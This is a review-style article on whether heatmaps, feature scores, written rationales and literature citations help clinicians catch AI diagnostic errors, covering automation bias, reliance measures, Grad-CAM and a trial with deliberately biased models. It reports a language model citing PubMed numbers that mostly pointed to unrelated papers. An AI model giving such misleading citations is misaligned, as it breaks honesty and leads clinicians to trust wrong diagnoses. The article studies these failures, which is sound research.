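# Model explanations and source citations as aids for clinicians detecting AI errors

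## What the aids are and how their effect on error detection is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now suggest diagnoses, grade scans and answer treatment questions for clinicians. Many also show an aid, which is anything displayed with the output to help the clinician judge it, such as a coloured overlay on the image, a paragraph of reasoning or a list of papers. AI advice is sometimes wrong, and in most hospitals and clinics the clinician who reads it is the last person who could notice. Aids are meant to make these errors easier to notice.

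In an invented case, a man of thirty has had burning pain in his hands and feet since childhood, sweats very little, and now has protein in his urine. He has Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. His physician types the findings into a language model, which returns a diagnosis of Sjögren's disease, an autoimmune condition. The accompanying explanation is that Sjögren's can damage the small nerve fibres, which would account for both the pain and the lack of sweating, and can affect the kidneys. All of that is true. The output also includes a reference, given as an identification number in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. The physician looks up the number and finds a real article in a real journal.

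Nothing so far has revealed the error. The stated reason omits the one finding that fits badly, pain since childhood, and the cited article may be about another disease. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports such mismatches in a test of three language models that were told to cite a PubMed number for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, produced 577 different numbers, of which only 15.3% led to clinically relevant papers and 78.9% led to papers from unrelated fields. A physician who checks only that the paper exists will be reassured even if it is irrelevant.

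Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by a fluent wrong answer. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions given to one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

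### The kinds of aid

For models that read images or calculate risks, the aid usually refers the clinician to the data behind the prediction. A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay marking the regions of a scan that most influenced the prediction. A display of similar past images puts the new scan next to earlier ones with known diagnoses, so that the reader can judge whether they are really alike. Feature scores, which suit models that work on tables of numbers or on text, show how much each blood test, vital sign or word raised or lowered the prediction.

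Language models added text-based aids. A written rationale explains in ordinary language why a diagnosis seems likely. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the usual argument for it, that it can help physicians understand and verify the suggestion. A literature citation sends the reader to a published work. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, review a widely promoted web tool that provides such citations and is free to verified health professionals in the United States and Canada. The clinician types a question and gets a summary of the research with a linked reference list. A link to the patient record leads to the note, test result or prescription behind a statement about the patient.

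Heatmaps, feature scores and rationales are explanations of why the model gave its output or why the output is right. A rationale may be medically sound but have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output. Citations and record links give the reader something outside the model to check the answer against, but they don't show how the model works.

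### What has to happen for an aid to expose an error

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), an analysis of experiments on AI-advised decisions, argues that what matters about an explanation is whether it helps the person verify the proposed answer. With a wrong answer in front of the clinician, that comes down to a chain of four links:

1. The aid differs, in some visible way, from what would have appeared beside a right answer.
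2. The clinician looks at it.
3. The clinician understands what the difference means.
4. The clinician changes the decision.

If any link fails, the error goes undetected. In the Fabry case, the rationale might read just as smoothly if the diagnosis were right, so it gives little sign of the error. The cited article does give a sign, because it concerns another disease, but a physician has to open it and read past the title page to find that out. Even then, the physician may decide that the citation is sloppy but the diagnosis is still right. If each of the four links held for 80% of the errors that reached it, the aid would expose about 41% of all errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and few busy clinicians would read as much as 80% of the explanations and citations.

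The requirement that the aid differ when the output is wrong is hard to meet. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. They point out that if all of a model's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever party is more accurate on average instead of judging case by case. An aid is therefore useful only where errors have detectable signs. An explanation can also look wrong when the answer is right, and a clinician who takes it seriously will then reject good advice.

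This chain also matters outside the laboratory. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that US law makes the clinician's ability to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation one condition for exempting software from regulation as a medical device. Later sections examine whether the links held when clinicians used each kind of aid.

### Automation bias

Clinicians may never evaluate the aid, because they can rely on the AI's suggestion instead of examining the case themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what it omits, without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition from Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues serving as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Mosier and colleagues distinguished commission errors, in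 which people follow a wrong suggestion, from omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The idea came from aviation research, and researchers later documented the same behaviour in clinical decision support.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on prescribing software that found both omission and commission errors. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition with no decision support. Explanations and citations can plausibly reduce mostly commission errors, because an alert that never fires comes with no rationale or reference.

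*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, recounts a mammography study that shows how much wrong AI suggestions can reduce readers' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, with suggestions that the readers believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. On those twelve, inexperienced readers graded 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers graded 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%. These figures do not carry over to a working clinic, because the product was fictitious and the researchers chose its error rate, but they do show that expertise reduced the effect without removing it.

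### Adoption of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice

To find out whether an aid helps, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore based their measures on a fixed sequence in which the person records a first answer alone, sees the AI's advice, and then records a final answer. They use a separate rate for each of two situations that can arise in this sequence.

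Adoption of correct advice covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right:

*Adoption = cases switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right*

Resistance to wrong advice covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong:

*Resistance = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong*

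Researchers call adoption relative AI reliance (RAIR) and resistance relative self-reliance (RSR). Both run from 0 to 1, and ideal use of advice would score 1 on each. Both measures are needed to judge how well a clinician uses advice, because a clinician who copies every suggestion scores 1 on adoption and 0 on resistance, while one who ignores every suggestion scores the reverse.

The measures leave out every case in which the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice agree. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because, when a person and a machine give the same answer throughout, nobody can tell which of them the person relied on. This is sensible, but sometimes both are wrong. An aid that led the clinician to notice this would be very valuable, and the measures would not capture that benefit.

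*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who decide before seeing the AI's advice may anchor on their first guess, and that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision first. Experiments with this sequence may therefore make clinicians seem less willing to change their minds than they would be at work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 began with an unaided decision. Only two of the 22 recruited people with relevant expertise, so much of what is known about reliance comes from laypeople doing tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Clinical researchers have begun to use the measures. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied both to physicians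 reading cited answers in dermatology.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

The most common measure is still the percentage of final decisions that were correct. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Thirty-three measured performance, 26 of them as accuracy or a similar measure. Only two used agreement with incorrect advice as a measure of clinicians' behavior.

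A hypothetical example shows what accuracy leaves out. Suppose a clinician is right in 70% of cases and an AI in 85%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 595, both are wrong in 45, only the AI is right in 255, and only the clinician is right in 105. Assume that nothing changes in the cases where both are right or both are wrong. Without an aid, the clinician adopts correct advice 60% of the time and rejects wrong advice 80% of the time. An aid that makes the AI more persuasive changes these rates to 80% and 40%.

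| Before the advice | Cases | Finally right, no aid (adoption 60%, resistance 80%) | Finally right, with aid (adoption 80%, resistance 40%) | Finally right, always copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | 595 | 595 | 595 |
| Only the AI right | 255 | 153 | 204 | 255 |
| Only the clinician right | 105 | 84 | 42 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 832 | 841 | 850 |

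Without the aid, the advice leads the clinician to correct 153 errors and to change 21 right decisions to wrong ones. With the aid, those numbers rise to 204 and 63. Accuracy increases from 83.2% to 84.1%, so a trial that reported only accuracy would show a modest benefit, even though three times as many right decisions were changed to wrong ones.

In the last column, a clinician who copies the AI every time reaches 85.0%, the best score in the table, but catches no AI errors. With these numbers, each percentage point of adoption adds 2.55 right decisions per 1,000 and each point of resistance adds only 1.05, because cases where only the AI is right are far more common than cases where only the clinician is right. Scoring by accuracy favors deference whenever the AI is more accurate than the clinician. *In Search of Verifiability* similarly observes that in published experiments where the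 AI outperforms the person, an explanation can often raise the joint score merely because explanations tend to make people trust the AI whether or not it is right.

The aid in the example brings 51 more corrections and 42 more spoiled decisions, so it does net harm if a spoiled decision matters more than about 1.2 times as much as a corrected one. Dismissing a cancer could easily outweigh avoiding a needless biopsy by more than that. Readers cannot weigh these effects if only the overall accuracies, 83.2% and 84.1%, are published.

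Real experiments have found the same opposing effects. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised adoption of correct advice compared with feature scores (by 0.3 to 32.9%, 99% confidence interval). They also lowered resistance to wrong advice compared with no explanation (by 1.0 to 24.6%, 95% confidence interval). The intervals are wide, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but their directions match those of the invented aid. The results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) were milder. Explanations in ordinary language raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. They did not detectably change how often participants overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them), and the paper warns against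 reading the gain as better discrimination between right and wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment had a more favourable result. They asked 199 laypeople to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews, and highlighted for some participants the words that had influenced the AI. With highlighting, adoption of correct advice rose from 29.6% to 38.9%. Resistance to wrong advice hardly changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. So an explanation can help people accept good advice without clearly making them worse at catching errors, though here it did not make them better at it either.

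### Why reported trust is not enough

Asking clinicians whether they trust a system is easy, and many studies do it. But trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, while clinicians catch or miss errors in individual cases. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people can rely on advice they distrust if they are short of time, and can reject advice from a system they generally trust.

Questionnaires can miss changes in how people use AI advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI with how often they agreed with its advice. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to report higher reliance, and those who used the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance. In the hotel experiment,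 highlighting words raised adoption of correct advice by nine percentage points, but average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with the highlighting and 4.45 without it.

Even if trust scores perfectly matched clinicians' behaviour, they would not show whether an aid helps, because agreeing with advice is good only when the advice is right. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in some studies and lowered it in others. Trust sometimes fell when the explanation accompanied incorrect advice, so a lower score can be a sign that the aid works.

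### Why a comparison group is needed

A simulation in primary care shows why it would be a mistake to attribute all of clinicians' errors to the AI, even when they received wrong advice and ended up with the same wrong answer.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians in Madrid hold 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients that ran on a voice model. The consultations used 40 deliberately hard cases. In 140 consultations, assigned at random, the physician could see an assistant that listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales, drawing on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. In the other 120, the assistant ran but the physician could not see it. Three other family physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing which consultations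 had shown the assistant.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and the physician's first-listed diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those (56.9%). That figure alone overstates automation bias, because physicians often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. In the 47 consultations where the suggestion was wrong but hidden, the physician's diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40.4%), presumably because the same symptoms misled both the physician and the AI.

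The difference between the two figures is the misplaced reliance that the display may have added. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, it was 17.0 percentage points (95% CI, −2.7 to 36.8; P = .09), which was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with either a large increase in misplaced reliance or none, and a study with about 50 wrong suggestions in each group had little chance of distinguishing between them.

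In the published counts, physicians matched a correct suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. Seeing the suggestion was therefore associated with a rise of about 18 percentage points in agreement with correct suggestions and about 16 points, before adjustment, in agreement with wrong ones. The numbers are small and the study was not designed for this comparison, but they suggest that physicians tended to follow whatever was on the screen more than they sorted good advice from bad.

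With the AI assistant, the share of consultations in which the physician's top three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 62.3% to 74.6% after adjustment. Physicians rated their satisfaction at 4.46 out of 5. The gain is probably overstated, because physicians without the assistant could not consult guidelines or search the internet as they might in practice. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is also among the affiliations listed on the paper.

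The 40.4% also casts doubt on the worked example's assumption that clinician and AI errors are independent. When both tend to fail on the same patients, the clinician is right in fewer of the cases the AI gets wrong, and so can catch fewer AI errors from their own knowledge. To help catch the others, an aid would have to supply something the clinician did not already have.

It is impossible to tell whether the rationales shown to the Madrid physicians did any of that. The rationales accompanied the suggestions in every assisted consultation, and the physicians gave no diagnosis before seeing them, so neither adoption nor resistance can be calculated. Separating the effect of the rationales from that of the suggestions would require another group of physicians who saw the same suggestions, right and wrong, without the rationales.

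## How heatmaps, similar images and feature scores are made

How the software computes heatmaps, similar images and feature scores affects what they can add to the clinician's own knowledge. All three are post hoc explanations, meaning a separate calculation produces them after the model has made its prediction.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, cite a survey that found two techniques to be the most common in that field: Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps, and similar-image retrieval. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the heatmap method for convolutional networks, a type of image model that applies layer after layer of filters to a picture. Each filter in the last such layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded in each part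 of the image. For a network that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia, the calculation has five steps:

1. For every cell of every feature map, find the gradient, which is how much the pneumonia score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients across each feature map. This gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
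4. Set negative totals to zero, so that only cells that raise the score remain.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray, smoothing between cells, and lay it over the image in colour.

The first four steps in symbols are:

*αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)*

*L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)*

Here *y* is the class score, *Aₖ(i, j)* is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, *Z* is the number of cells in a map, *αₖ* is the weight of map *k*, and *L* is the heatmap. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

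Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. A cell with values of 4 and 3 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.1 and appears in colour. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets −1.0, which the method sets to zero. That cell counted against pneumonia, but the clinician sees a blank area.

The grid is also coarse. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used a common convolutional network, DenseNet-121, whose last feature maps measure 10 by 10 cells. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would span 3.5 cm, which is wider than a lung nodule. The smoothing in the last step makes the heatmap look more precise than it is.

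They also point out that in networks built like this one, the map's values, before the negative ones are removed, add up to a fixed multiple of the class score plus a constant. The heatmap therefore shows how the score is spread over the image. A clinician who treats a bright map as a second piece of evidence for the diagnosis is counting the same evidence twice.

### Boxes, similar images and feature scores

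Some software draws a bounding box around the suspicious area. Selvaraju and colleagues made boxes from heatmaps by keeping every pixel above 15% of the maximum and drawing a rectangle around the largest connected patch, so a second lesion elsewhere would get no box. Other boxes come from detection models trained on lesions that people have marked. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, recommended detection models or segmentation models (which outline the lesion) for locating abnormalities. A detector's box marks where the model predicts a finding, which the reader can check. A box made from a heatmap shows only where a classifier's score came from, but the two can look the same on the screen.

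To find similar images, the model typically converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the software retrieves the stored pictures whose lists are closest to that of the patient's image. If those pictures look nothing like the patient's lesion, the clinician has a reason to doubt the prediction. But the retrieval system in Xu and colleagues' experiments showed only images with the same label as the prediction. If such a system mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma, it will show only melanomas, and the clinician won't see the harmless moles that might have revealed the error.

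The best-known kind of feature score is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes it as showing how much each feature contributed to the difference between a given prediction and the average prediction. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it, averaged over many combinations of the other features.

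A model that predicts sepsis might give an average risk of 10% across all patients and a risk of 34% for one of them. That patient's feature scores might be +15 percentage points for blood lactate, +8 for heart rate, +4 for age and −3 for normal blood pressure, which add up to the 24-point difference. If someone mistyped the lactate, the clinician may well notice, because the largest score belongs to a value that disagrees with the laboratory report. If the lactate is correct but high because the patient has just had a seizure, the scores look the same as they would in sepsis, because the seizure was not an input and so has no score.

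### An error that a heatmap can expose and one that it cannot

Heatmaps could help physicians see whether a model is "mistakenly focusing on irrelevant spots", according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example from a vision transformer, a type of image model that divides a picture into patches and computes how much weight, or attention, each patch gets. On one chest X-ray with the annotation "D CLINO" in the top-left corner, one of the model's many attention components put 34.6% of its weight on the patch containing the text, 68 times the share under an even spread, and almost none on the lungs. The same component favoured the corners in 123 of 200 X-rays.

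A pneumonia model might rely on a marker in the corner of the film, perhaps because the hospital that supplied its training images used the marker mostly for very sick patients. A faithful heatmap would highlight that corner, and any physician would know that pneumonia is not there. The physician would learn that the model's diagnosis has no good basis, although the patient might still have pneumonia.

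A heatmap shows which part of an image the model relied on, but not what the model inferred from it. Suppose a model correctly picks out a white patch in the right lower lung but calls it pneumonia when it is really a collapsed segment of lung. The heatmap highlights the patch, just as it would if the patient had pneumonia, so it doesn't reveal the error. Making the heatmap more faithful would not help, because it already shows accurately which region the model used.

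Misreading a patch is probably the more common problem. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests of DenseNet-121, more than 97% of the findings it flagged had heatmaps at least as concentrated on the chest as an evenly coloured heatmap would be, but about half to two-thirds of its flags were wrong, depending on the hospital.

### Whether the map depends on the model

A heatmap can reveal reliance on a marker only if it is faithful. In an early test of this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, damaged trained networks to see whether the maps changed. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network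 they randomised. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has learned nothing about the task.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. Newer methods can fail too. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomising the last block of a transformer changed the predicted class in a third to two-thirds of images, but LeGrad maps barely changed, with correlations above 0.93 with the originals. Grad-CAM passed again in Chapagai and colleagues' study, where randomising DenseNet-121's final layer produced maps with an average correlation of 0.03 with the originals. Passing is a low bar because it shows only that the map has some relation to the model.

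A stricter test removes the regions that the map marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heatmap methods this way on a breast MRI model and found that the results depended heavily on how they removed the regions. When they excluded regions from the model's internal calculation, average confidence over the whole removal process was 0.336 for Grad-CAM's order of importance and 0.512 for a random order, so Grad-CAM clearly did better. When they painted the regions black, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.347 and 0.355. Black squares don't resemble anything in a normal scan, so they probably disrupt the model wherever they are. A developer could report either result as a test of faithfulness.

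### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

Researchers also check whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the area radiologists outlined. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 520 findings from Stanford Hospital and got a hit rate of 57.5% for Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 and 38.1% on a vision transformer. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point scored 88.8%. The rate varied greatly with the disease. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts in images from the hospital that supplied its training data, but 5.3% for pleural thickening, a subtle change in the lining of the lung, in images from Vietnam. Three-dimensional scans can be harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps and found that 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of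 the lesion.

When a heatmap misses a lesion, the map may be wrong, or the model may really have relied on something else. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tried to separate these explanations. Grad-CAM's peak fell on 44% of cancers in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide tumours, and 58% in other breasts. About half of this gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between the cases, mainly that cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks. Jaheen then digitally filled in each lesion with the surrounding tissue. This lowered the malignancy score less in dense breasts, so the models were relying less on the cancer there, and some of the misplaced maps may have correctly shown what the models used. Radiologists cannot run this experiment, so they will not know which explanation applies when a map misses a lesion.

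### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also build a model with a known flaw and see whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age from them. They counted a network as flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays made it assign more than 85% of them to the pre-puberty group. They compared the flawed network's maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The four methods tested, which did not include Grad-CAM, scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they picked out the tag when it was in the image. The methods did poorly when the planted signal was a blurred background, which has no obvious shape to highlight.

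The same methods also gave false alarms. When the tag was present, maps from normal networks, which did not rely on it, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map. If a heatmap highlights a marker in the corner of an X-ray, that is therefore a reason to suspect the model used the marker, but not proof.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 out of 5. Highlighting the influential pixels lowered it to 3 (neutral), whether or not participants knew what flaw to look for. The median fell to 2, a rejection, only among participants who knew about the possible flaw and saw a score for how much the model depended on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some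 explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody has thought of. Clinicians reading one scan at a time are still in a worse position than these participants, who were at least trying to judge the model.

### Whether maps give warning of individual errors

These tests measure whether a map is faithful or well placed, but a clinician needs to know whether a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested directly whether heatmaps can show this. They trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per model across that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. For each flagged finding, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest, then checked whether correct flags scored higher than incorrect ones. They used the area under the curve (AUROC) to measure how well the scores separated the two groups, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning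 perfect separation.

| DenseNet-121, flagged findings | Concentration of heatmap on chest | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was modestly useful for detecting errors, but the heatmap measure was not useful at two of the three sites. Adding it to an error detector based on confidence made the detector slightly worse in Hanoi, and for both models the results ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 at any site. Clinicians would have learned more from a confidence figure next to the diagnosis than from this property of the heatmap.

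The study did not involve clinicians, and concentration on the chest is a crude measure, because a map centred on the wrong lung scores as well as one centred on the lesion. A radiologist would notice the difference, so heatmaps might still help expert readers. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues found a more worrying failure in a commercial prototype. Its AUROC could fall by 8.6% without any effect on its heatmaps, so a radiologist could not detect the extra errors from them.

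### Whether unfaithful explanations can still be useful

Some critics reject post hoc explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are only approximations but deny that this makes them useless. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments, and medicine relies on those explanations anyway. For example, a radiologist may recognise a cancer at a glance and only afterwards mention its irregular border. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which heatmaps helped radiologists find lung lesions.

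An explanation can be useful without copying the model's computation. If a radiologist mentions an irregular border and the border is smooth, a colleague has grounds to doubt the diagnosis, however the radiologist reached it. A heatmap centred on healthy lung can raise the same kind of doubt, even if it only roughly reflects how the model reached its output.

The reply does not cover errors in how the model reached its answer. If a model relies on a marker and an unfaithful map highlights the lung instead, the physician will examine the lung and miss the model's reliance on the marker. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations may not reliably detect such shortcuts. They also describe a manager who rejects a proposal, citing lack of money, when the real motive is fear for their own position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change the decision.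 Likewise, a clinician who confirms that the stated reason for a diagnosis is sound has not learned what would make the model give a different answer.

The comparison with human experts also suits some aids better than others. "Irregular border" and a lactate value in a list of feature scores are both statements about the patient that can be false. A heatmap contains no such statement. It is like a colleague who points at the white patch in the right lower lung but can't say what is abnormal about it, which is little help in deciding whether the patch is pneumonia or a collapsed segment.

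## Trials of heatmaps and feature scores alongside wrong predictions

A heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but it might still make a clinician doubt the prediction if those parts are clearly irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. They built models with known flaws that the heatmaps would reveal, and showed the predictions to 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states.

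### A model that judged pneumonia by age

The trial was a vignette study, in which clinicians assess written or imaged cases instead of live patients. Each participant worked online through nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, the clinician judged separately whether each of three conditions was a cause, namely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Accuracy was the share of these judgements that matched the patients' reference labels.

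The Hospitalist gives the order of the cases. Two came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, then six with AI, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The AI scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. In three of the six AI cases, all the scores came from a standard model. In the other three, the score for one diagnosis came from a systematically biased model, which errs predictably because it relies on a feature that is not evidence of the disease. The trial's registration, which the trial-listing site Syfrah reproduces, describes three of these:

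- The pneumonia model gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or over.
- The heart failure model gave a high score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The COPD model gave a high score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Each clinician saw only one of the three biases and did not know which scores were biased. A biased score could still be right by chance. For example, an 84-year-old woman may well have pneumonia, but she would have received the same score without it.

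The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps and 231 to see none. The software made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM and displayed one only when a score was above 50. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two examples. The standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia highlighted part of the lung, while the biased model's heatmap for a patient without pneumonia highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age, which shows in bone density, and then presented its output as a pneumonia score. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such maps obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

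Showing heatmaps only for scores above 50 suited this trial because the biased models erred by overcalling disease, so each overcall came with a heatmap. A model that gave a real case of pneumonia a score of 20 would have shown no heatmap. Hospital software that follows the same rule cannot use heatmaps to reveal a diagnosis the model missed.

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in each condition.

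| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmaps | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no heatmaps | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Without heatmaps, most of the drop was in specificity (the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it), meaning that clinicians accepted the model's false alarms.

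Heatmaps reduced the loss in accuracy by 2.3 points (95% CI, −2.7 to 7.2), or a fifth. The interval includes zero, so the trial did not show a benefit, but the data are compatible with anything from heatmaps slightly increasing the loss to their recovering a little under two-thirds of it. Clinicians who saw heatmaps were still clearly less accurate than they had been with no AI, so heatmaps did not make the biased model safe to use.

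### Why obvious heatmaps failed

The researchers had made the heatmaps for wrong answers look different, so the failure must have come at a later step. Clinicians may not have looked at the heatmaps, may not have understood what coloured bones meant, or may have understood and kept the diagnosis anyway. Accuracy alone does not show which of these happened.

Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who has never heard of a model using age as a shortcut for pneumonia might take coloured ribs on a heatmap for a quirk of the display. Similarly, in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, people rejected the flawed classifier outright only if they knew what flaw to look for. If heatmaps had fully protected the third of clinicians who knew about bias and done nothing for the rest, the average recovery would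 have been about 3.8 points (a third of 11.3), which is well inside the interval. So heatmaps might work for informed clinicians. The trial did not test this, because its randomised groups differed only in the type of bias and in whether they saw heatmaps, not in whether they were warned about bias.

Another possibility is that heatmaps are hard to read. In the University of Michigan account, Jabbour notes that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Most participants managed patients on the ward, and a radiologist might have found a heatmap over the spine stranger than they did. The researchers suggested that training or a description in words might help more. A sentence stating that the score is based on bone density would at least remove the need to interpret colours.

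The online setting is a weaker reason to discount the result, because it is hard to say in which direction it distorted the result. People answering a survey have no patient at risk and may skim, which would shrink the effect of any aid. But a hospitalist with a full ward may skim too, and has more to lose by stopping to study an image.

### Marked regions against similar images

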